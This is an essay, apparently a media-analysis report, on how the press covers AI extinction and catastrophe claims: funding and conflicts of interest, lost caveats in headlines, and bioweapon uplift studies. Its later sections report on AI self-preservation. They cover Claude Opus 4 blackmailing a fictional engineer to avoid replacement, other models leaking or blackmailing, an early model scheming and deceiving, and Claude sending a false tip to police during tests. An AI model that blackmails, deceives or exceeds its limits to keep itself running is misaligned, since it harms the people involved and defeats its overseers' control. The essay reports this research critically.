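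Bode is careless with some of his facts. He mocked Coxon for having been at Anthropic for "all of four months", leaving out more than two years at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the extinction scenario absurd, but he put Coxon's time at the two companies at about three years and complained of false claims about Coxon's career. Bode also says Coxon believes that software has become sentient. Coxon's resignation post, as Serazio and Ball quote it, is about superintelligence and contains no such claim.

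### Do the companies mean it?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse him of lying. He concedes that the risks can be real, but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. The argument therefore contains two separate claims, one about intention (companies warn in order to sell) and one about effect (the warnings help them sell).

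There is fairly good evidence against the claim that people give these warnings for profit. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei and other people worried about superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he can't have taken up the view to sell their products. Others have risked a lot of money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions, though Bode says he had already made a small fortune.

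Academics with no shares in AI companies are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of whom worked outside the companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alarm can bring academics research grants, but they don't profit from selling chatbots. Alexander overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until just before he spoke out.

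A company that believed its own warnings would presumably repeat them where exaggeration has legal consequences. Anthropic did this in October 2026, in the prospectus that American law requires before a share sale. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the length of its risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. But lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that the company also presented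 the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which makes the prospectus a strong example of Serazio's point that a warning can be both sincere and promotional.

How fast a company builds may also not show whether its warnings are sincere. Amodei has called for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace, yet Anthropic has signed deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a similar complaint about the executives who signed the 2023 pause letter, none of whom paused. The usual defence is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. That may well be true, and if it is, a sincere company would build as fast as a cynical one.

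Support for regulation is better evidence of a company's sincerity than a warning alone, but it too has a selfish explanation. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity invites rules that will cost it money. Cynics answer that strict rules would hurt small rivals more, and that governments might end up trusting only a few large firms with the technology. Whether large firms would benefit depends on the rule, which reporters can check by reading the bill. A licence with a high fixed cost favours companies that can afford it, while a duty that applies only to the largest models falls mainly on the companies that issue the warnings.

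### Do the warnings sell anything?

Serazio's claim about effect is harder to judge, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising book clubs, writing a child's fan letter and handling eulogies. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it in their paid advertising. Investors, however, may be more impressed by talk of enormous power.

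Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He concludes that AI executives found a new trick in drawing attention to future catastrophes so that present harms seem small. But if companies with dangerous products normally profit by minimising the danger, executives who stress it may have some reason besides profit. Kayser-Bril's main political example is von der Leyen's 2023 speech, in which she repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules for American companies. She also urged quick adoption of the AI Act, which companies trying to avoid binding rules would not have wanted.

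The warnings may even have harmed the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes AI founders as baffled when people take them at their word. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' bad opinion of AI. Sacks has political reasons to say so, but he and Serazio make opposite predictions, which a researcher could test by measuring how customers and investors respond to a warning. The sales-pitch argument plausibly explains how warnings might help a company, but so far there is little evidence that they have.

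### Campaigns that pay for attention

Like companies, campaign groups benefit when people hear about extinction. They exist to spread the warning, and their donations and influence depend partly on how many people they reach. For about a decade, rich donors from the technology industry concentrated on persuading elite institutions that the risk was serious, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and nonprofits. Many of the people they supported went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government.

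Some groups have since turned to the general public. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described how ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays video creators to cover the subject. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in California required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

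A video's view count shows only that people started watching. Paying a host doesn't guarantee that the host agrees with the sponsor, and some sponsored videos cover ordinary topics such as how fast AI is improving. Hank Green, the SciShow host, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other views seriously.

Competition for viewers can distort a warning even when no campaign is paying. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

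Newspapers have the same incentive. Freethink quoted a Guardian journalist who said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios, though this is only one pair of articles.

### The networks behind the sources

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, wrote the Freethink essay. She mainly criticizes journalists for quoting warnings about AI without telling readers that many of the speakers belong to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists try to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, and many of them give high priority to preventing extinction. The rationalist movement grew out of online forums about clear reasoning, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that advanced AI could kill everyone. According to Weiss-Blatt, the movements'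 largest funders have been the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for the speaker's work.

She doesn't count how many stories leave out the funders, so "rarely" is her impression, though a plausible one. Readers of a typical story about a nonprofit's warning learn little about the group except that it is a nonprofit, even when it has received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation, as the Future of Life Institute has.

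Alexander's general reply, in his essay, is that people outside the companies share the concern and that it is older than the companies. Weiss-Blatt lists him among the rationalist movement's leading figures, so he has a side in this dispute. His evidence also supports part of her case. Amodei's discussion in 2013 was with Yudkowsky, which suggests that a company head and some of the nonprofits now criticising his industry got their ideas from the same small circle. Journalists should not treat them as independent witnesses when they agree. The survey of conference researchers is harder to explain this way because it reached far beyond that circle. It is also harder to explain the range of public figures, from Bannon to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who endorsed a recent declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, though many of them don't share the fear of extinction.

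### Who pays for AI journalism

Some of the same donors fund reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the center as close to the AI safety movement. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, provided 89% of that money and Tallinn provided 8%. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, which Tarbell-funded journalists are likely to cover.

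In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a podcast for NPR by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who reported on the 2023 extinction statement for the New York Times. NPR gets another $250,000 for a desk that will cover AI, politics and money. Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 each.

The Tarbell Center has stricter safeguards than many funders. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the centre keeps donors out of its own work and stays out of editorial decisions in the newsrooms it supports. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its funding. Fellows control their own reporting. Roose said Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Newton's earlier publication.

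Abu-Fadel asks how an organisation tied to one side of a policy debate can separate its interests from the journalism it supports. Tarbell's safeguards only partly address this problem. They can stop a donor from rewriting an article, but a funder also influences the news by deciding which subjects get a reporter. Tarbell's priorities include scrutiny of leading AI companies and their political spending, which is valuable work and also what a campaigner for regulation would choose.

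AI companies fund journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculated that OpenAI had distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms in the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell has received since it was founded. He called OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Anthropic had made no such grants. Tofel disclosed in the same paragraph that two of the organisations distributing the money were occasional clients of his. The Washington Post likewise disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI in its article on ControlAI, which the Inquirer carried.

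### Money against regulation

People who dismiss the warnings can have at least as much money at stake as people who give them. A company that avoids new safety rules saves the cost of compliance, and its investors profit if it can release products sooner. LeCun is the only one of the three godfathers who says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun held the same view long before he had the company, so Alexander's defence of Amodei also applies to him.

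The best-documented money went into the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
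|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a related nonprofit that may not spend its money on elections |
| Spending on Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

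The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Committees with similar aims, including some backed by Meta, call people who worry about extinction "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Like Bode, these committees question the motives behind the warnings, but they think the warnings obstruct the industry, whereas Bode thinks they serve it.

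The side that wanted stronger rules spent more in Bores's primary, but he still lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and other political groups. Both totals include money from both sides, so a journalist who quoted either as money spent against regulation would mislead readers.

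OpenAI shows why reporters should look at political donations as well as signed statements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 extinction statement, while its president became one of the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation. The two men may disagree, and a person can fear extinction and still think state laws are a poor remedy. But readers who know only that Altman signed will probably assume that OpenAI's leaders want stricter rules.

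### Which interests to disclose

A news report can disclose most of these interests in a sentence or two. It should tell readers whether a source works or has worked for an AI company or owns shares in one, and who funds the source's organisation. If a campaign paid for a video or a grant paid for the reporting, the audience should know. The outlet should also disclose its own contracts with AI companies. The same rules apply to sceptics, because an investor who calls extinction a fantasy has an interest in the subject, and so does a critic whose organisation raises money to fight other harms from AI.

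Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a person's word, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, since both large shareholders and unpaid professors can be right or wrong about AI. The tobacco executives in Kayser-Bril's example had an obvious motive to question the evidence that smoking was harmful. That motive was a reason to distrust them, but it took medical research to show that they were wrong.

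Motive matters most when nobody can check the evidence. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI's model could get into Hugging Face because engineers had switched off safeguards and left it a route to the internet. Investigators can establish whether that is true without knowing anything about her finances. But outsiders can't examine the judgement behind Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Ball complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at the number. A reporter should ask him that, as well as what shares he owns.

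## How a hypothetical scenario becomes a headline

A warning can change beyond its author's recognition before it reaches readers, even if it is sincere and the journalist reporting it has nothing to gain. Several people shorten it along the way, and the words that limit a claim are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

CBS News worded Coxon's warning in two ways when it interviewed him in September 2026. Its headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, made the danger depend on AI becoming more capable. According to the label on the accompanying video, he had said AI "could kill us all". This wording omits the condition, so it doesn't distinguish a future system from the AI that people already have on their phones.

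Changing "could" to "will" turns a possibility into a prediction, as the Danish headline about Hinton in Dublin did. The plain present tense can have nearly the same effect and is easier to miss. English uses it for habits, as in "that dog bites", so "AI resorts to blackmail" suggests something that happens regularly.

Coverage can also present an invented scenario as a real event. In *'BLACKMAILING HUMANS'*, an October post on the Investment Watch Blog, Mark (2026) promised readers "4 Real Cases of AI Blackmailing its Creators", although the post's summary placed the behaviour in "recent safety tests".

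Other outlets then copy the result without checking the source. Inshorts' *Anthropic's new AI model blackmails engineers to avoid shutdown* summarizes a long safety report in two sentences for users of a news app, and neither sentence mentions that the company and the engineer were fictional.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. Robinson and Bridgewater summarised the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They covered Hamilton's talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator*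 films.

They reported that in "one simulated test" a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying the sites. An operator who said no kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. "We were training it in simulation," Hamilton said, according to the summary.

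By 1 June the story had reached the news. A post on the technology forum Slashdot, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*, preserves the headline and first sentence that Vice originally published. The headline includes the word "simulated", but a hurried reader could easily think that a person had died during an exercise. At 8:37 that evening Vice put quotation marks round "kills" and added details to make clear that nobody had died.

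Other outlets used stronger words. The defence news site The War Zone described the drone as going "full Terminator", and Defence Connect titled its story *Skynet goes rogue*, a joke taken from the conference summary. The web address of a story in the Indian magazine Swarajya changed the single drone to "drones" that "execute" their operator, though the story also reported the Air Force's denial.

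Within hours, Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told the news site Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Vice changed its story again at 12:55 am on 2 June, and by 7:30 am it had received a statement from the society. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone came from a "thought experiment" devised outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The society put a notice on its own summary the same day.

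Stefanek also said that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, which is hard to accept. Jabberwocking's *When AI goes rogue* pointed out that Hamilton repeatedly referred to training and a simulation in his first account. The thought experiment had therefore already been presented as an actual event before any news outlet reported it. The first reporters copied their source accurately, but made the mistake of publishing before anyone had confirmed the story. For the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, the reporter spent several hours calling experts in defence and AI, all of whom were very sceptical.

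The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* still contains the site's original article, which gave good reasons for doubt. The site questioned why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side, when programmers could have made such an attack impossible, and how it could fire on the human whose permission it needed to fire. The site had asked the Air Force for more information but published without waiting for the answer.

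Some uncertainty remains about the denial. The War Zone noted that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base, and Full Fact wrote in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run. But nobody has produced evidence that this simulation took place, and Hamilton was in a good position to know whether it had.

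It matters whether the simulation took place, because a simulation can surprise the people who run it. If a drone had attacked its operator in a realistic simulation, that would be some evidence about how such systems behave. In a thought experiment, the storyteller decides what the drone does. Hamilton may well be right that the outcome is plausible, but his story is not independent evidence of that.

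The corrections reached the larger outlets quickly. Vice, The War Zone, Fox News and PC Gamer rewrote their headlines, and PC Gamer's became *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. The first paragraph under The War Zone's new headline still describes a simulated test. Web addresses usually stay the same when a headline changes, so anyone who shares the link to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim* also shares the old wording, "kills operator". Defence Connect kept its original headline and opening.

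Some people continued to spread the story after the denial. The entertainment site LADbible published *AI controlled military drone 'kills' its human operator in simulation test* (Harker, 2023) at 5:02 pm British time on 2 June, with the denial in the line under the headline. An Instagram video posted that day repeated the story as fact. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) on 5 June, four days after Vice's first correction.

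### A threat in a fictional company

Hamilton's drone never existed, even as software. Two years later, newspapers reported on an AI model that had actually written threats, but in a scenario its testers had made up.

Anthropic published a system card, a safety report, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one group of tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They also designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. In one version, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

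That figure describes what the model did when it had only two options. Anthropic wrote in the same document that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. It added that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The high figure is compatible with the description of such actions as rare, because the figure applies only to the two-option scenario, but a reader who sees only one of them will be misled.

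Of eight headlines about the finding, none mentioned that the company was fictional, and only Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* included the word "tests". The others lost different parts of the original:

- BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* kept one condition, the threat of removal, but left out the lack of alternatives.
- PC Gamer kept the figure, with a headline that Claude "will resort to blackmail in 84 percent of rollouts". A rollout is a single run of a test, but few readers will know that.
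- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described an ability, which is accurate, although "ability" gives no idea of when the model used it.
- The Decoder reported that the model "blackmailed an engineer", in the past tense, as if the engineer existed.
- Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaced the fictional engineer with the real people who built the model.

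Most of the articles were much better than their headlines. The BBC explained that the model had only two choices. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", and PC Gamer warned that the 84% figure "requires context". People who saw only the headline in a feed missed these details.

A headline that dismissed the result as make-believe would have been wrong too. Engineers crash cars on purpose to learn how they behave in a collision, and a newspaper wouldn't report such a test as a road accident or tell readers to ignore it. In a later Anthropic study, *Agentic misalignment*, models from every developer tested turned to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour in at least some cases when that was the only way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation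 was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a test.

Reporters also had reason not to rely entirely on Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour did not amount to a major new risk. Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic had hired, advised against releasing an early version of the model because that version schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic thought it did so largely because it was too ready to follow harmful instructions, a fault the company later reduced. Nolan reported Apollo's advice, but the BBC did not.

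The finding kept returning to the news, sometimes with different numbers. Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) took its figure from the later study, and its headline again replaced the fictional engineer with real testers. By then the result was a year old. Old headlines that "AI resorts to blackmail" may not describe newer models. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had not attempted blackmail in any scenario of Anthropic's test.

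An incident described as "only a test" can still have effects outside the test. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, October 2026) reported that Claude models had contacted real police with a false tip and filed visa forms while Anthropic was testing them.

Some journalists feared that alarming headlines would make companies more secretive. Goldman (2025) praised Anthropic in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* for publishing the blackmail result, and worried that the backlash would discourage its rivals from doing the same. Her examples of secrecy were an OpenAI model released without a system card in April 2025 and a Google card that appeared in March, weeks late. Both came before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. Anthropic, at least, was still publishing embarrassing results in October 2026, and by then the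 White House required disclosure.

### Where exaggeration enters

The drone story was already wrong when it reached newsrooms, whereas newsrooms themselves dropped the caveats from the blackmail story. Two cases aren't enough to tell which is more common, but researchers have studied the question in health news.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. Petroc Sumner and colleagues looked for advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and animal research presented as if it applied to people.

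| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so. Much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists may therefore begin in university press offices, often with the scientists' approval. The study was observational and does not prove this, since some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. It also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage than other releases.

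For AI stories, it is useful to check the document closest to the source. The society's conference summary acted as the press release for Hamilton's talk, and reporters repeated its error. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release had a stronger headline than the statement it announced. The blackmail coverage looks more like the last column of the table, where the release is careful but the news coverage isn't.

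A designed test of an AI model is roughly like a medical experiment on mice. It can reveal a real danger, but someone still has to show that the result holds in ordinary use.

The percentages describe British health news in 2011, so they do not apply to AI coverage. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration only because every story was based on a scientific paper, and many catastrophe claims are not. When Hinton gives his opinion on the radio, a researcher can check whether a headline goes beyond what he said, but has no agreed standard for judging whether he went beyond the evidence.

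### Inside the newsroom

At many newspapers an editor, not the reporter, writes the headline. This may explain why an article can call a test "highly contrived" under a headline that doesn't mention the test. Headline space is limited, and an online article can need several titles. The Next Web gave Stan's article one title that ended with "during testing" and another, for social media, that stopped at "police".

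News agencies spread both good and bad reporting. An agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press sends the same text to many outlets, and each can add its own headline. That is how O'Brien's careful report on the superintelligence statement got a more alarming headline in Fortune. The drone story spread in a similar way, but without an agency. Slashdot's *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator* quoted the technology site Ars Technica, which traced the reports in several outlets back to the society's summary. A reader who saw the story in five places might have thought five newsrooms had confirmed it, when all five relied on two writers' notes of one talk. Copies are also hard to correct. The site DP Tribune carried what appears to be the Fox News article under Fox's first wording, which Fox could not change when it revised its own page.

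Hypothetical catastrophes are hard to illustrate because nobody can photograph them. The War Zone put trailers for *WarGames* and *The Terminator* in its drone article. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) corrected the story beside a picture credited to DALL-E, an AI image generator. The BBC illustrated the blackmail test with a picture of a phone showing Claude's logo, which is dull but adds no further claim to the story.

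Editors can also see how many people click on each story, so they soon learn which wording attracts clicks. Spartz was responding to the same kind of numbers when he put "murder" in his video's title. On Slashdot, the original drone story drew 212 comments and the denial drew 54. That is only one pair of posts, and people may comment on a story because they doubt it, but an editor looking at those numbers would have little reason to give the denial more space. The health study is slightly more encouraging, since journalists picked up sober press releases about as readily as exaggerated ones, but it measured what newsrooms covered, not what their readers clicked on.

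## Claims about AI and biological attacks

News stories describe a biological attack more concretely than any other catastrophe they connect with AI. In these stories, someone uses an AI model to help make a deadly virus and then releases it. Researchers can test parts of this claim about misuse by giving people an AI model and measuring what they manage to do. Readers therefore have more evidence for judging it than they have for most catastrophe claims, provided that the news tells them about the tests.

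### What Bill Gates said

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known version of the claim in two interviews in September 2026. NBC released excerpts from the first on the 25th and broadcast it on *Meet the Press* on the 27th. The second, with the New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein, came out on the 29th. Gates is neither an AI researcher nor a biologist, but he has warned about pandemics since at least 2015.

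Gulf News' *AI could cause billion deaths* (2026) reports that NBC asked Bill Gates whether AI could end humanity, and that he answered it was "certainly powerful enough" to drive events that cause a billion deaths. According to Scribner's *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (2026), Gates then said it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", which is closer to a no than a yes, but added that there had never been a weapon as powerful as people with ill intent using the latest AI tools.

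Gates said that "the thing that's urgent has to do with bad people using AI", as opposed to AI "going off on its own", in a Politico passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). He thought AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. But he did not dismiss loss of control altogether, since he also told NBC that AI would become "insanely smarter than we are" over the next several years.

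Gates went further with Klein, saying that AI's ability to "empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" already "exists today" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). He dated this ability to "early this year" (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*).

Gates thinks a disaster that kills a billion people is possible, but he attached no probability or date to it. His remark to Klein that the ability "exists today" is about present systems, so evidence can count for or against it. He also told Klein that small groups could now use AI to design a pathogen worse than smallpox, a task that once took the resources of a state. A skilled team designing a new virus needs very different help from an amateur copying a known one, so tests on amateurs provide little evidence about skilled teams.

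In January 2026, Fortune published *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026), whose headline made a milder comparison, to the COVID pandemic. Most estimates put COVID deaths in the tens of millions at most, so the disaster in the September headlines was more than ten times as large.

### What the headlines kept

Some outlets made the number bigger. TMZ's *Bill Gates Says A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People* (2026) added "at least". The Jerusalem Post's *AI could 'kill billions' if used by bad actors, Bill Gates warns* put "kill billions" in quotation marks, although other outlets quoted Gates as saying "a billion deaths".

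Others changed the outcome Gates described. Scribner wrote in the first sentence that Gates foresaw a future in which AI "wipes out humanity", and put the remark about 100% a few lines below. Reyes (2026) wrote in the New York Post article *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns* that misuse could lead to "humanity's near extinction". The deaths of a billion people, about an eighth of the world's population, would be the worst disaster in history, but some seven billion people would survive.

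The News International's *AI won't wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026) erred in the other direction by turning "pretty hard" into "won't". The same article attributed a warning of human extinction to "anthropologists", apparently meaning researchers at Anthropic. A day later the newspaper ran a second story, *Bill Gates warns unchecked AI could 'cause a billion deaths'* (2026). Both stories came from one interview, but a reader who saw both could reasonably have thought Gates had changed his mind overnight.

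Fortune and Gulf News both quoted the sentence about the most powerful weapon but left out its opening clause about 100%. The cut matters more in Gulf News, which printed the question about ending humanity without the words that answered it. Gulf News also printed a large-type quotation that called for a ban on AI that improves itself, and credited it to Gates. According to the article's text, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said it. Khanna was talking about loss of human control, which Gates had just described as the less urgent danger.

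The headlines also differed in whether they kept the point that somebody has to misuse the technology. Fortune's ("AI in the wrong hands") and the Post's ("could be used to kill") did. Gulf News made AI itself the cause. So did International Business Times UK's *Bill Gates Issues a Chilling Warning* (2026), though the line beneath its headline mentioned misuse in biological research. LADbible's *Bill Gates issues chilling warning that AI could 'cause a billion deaths'* (2026) had used almost the same headline the evening before.

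Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, reported the NBC interview for Engadget under a headline about what Gates wanted done. That was a fair choice, because Gates spent much of the interview asking for laws that require safeguards and monitoring, but the headline didn't indicate how large a danger he had in mind.

The summary of The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026) may be the most alarming of all. It begins with the statement that Gates thinks alarmism about AI "hasn't gone far enough".

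### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

One of the most repeated pieces of evidence is about chemicals rather than germs. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a model for discovering medicines had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, after they set it to look for toxicity. They made none of the molecules and relied on software to predict how toxic they were. Making a chemical weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill. Unlike a virus, a chemical cannot spread from person to person, and that spread is what makes a virus capable of killing on the scale that Gates described.

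In 2022 the technology site The Verge fairly described the result as 40,000 "possible chemical weapons". The same number appeared in the Japanese headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026). The summary under the headline is more balanced and ends with the point that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough.

The debate extended to chatbots in July 2023, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that AI could then supply some but not all of the knowledge needed for a biological attack. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply the rest and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. The period he named ended in July 2026. Like Matt Clifford's two-year forecast, Amodei's was about what AI would be able to do, so the later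 tests are the proper check on it.

Those tests measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine provides no uplift, even if its answers look frightening.

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published one of the first large tests of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. A dozen teams of about three people played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. A week later OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points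 higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

Coverage of RAND's study shows how much a story's timing can matter. RAND published an interim report in October 2023, before it had compared the teams, and the Guardian covered it under the headline "AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, report finds". The comparison three months later did not support the claim that the chatbots of 2023 improved attack plans. But the interim report included examples of worrying answers, which are easier to turn into a headline than the judges' finding of no difference between the teams.

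A written plan is also a limited test. Someone can write a good plan but be unable to carry it out. A person with a poor plan might also get much further by asking a chatbot for help at every step, which judges would not see from the finished plan.

### Safeguards without proof

In 2025 companies began to act before the evidence was conclusive. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In the company's own trials, AI help had made novices notably better at planning how to acquire such weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this result contributed to the decision to add protections, and that earlier studies of such uplift had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said at the time that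 it had not established that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it tightened protections on its ChatGPT agent two months later.

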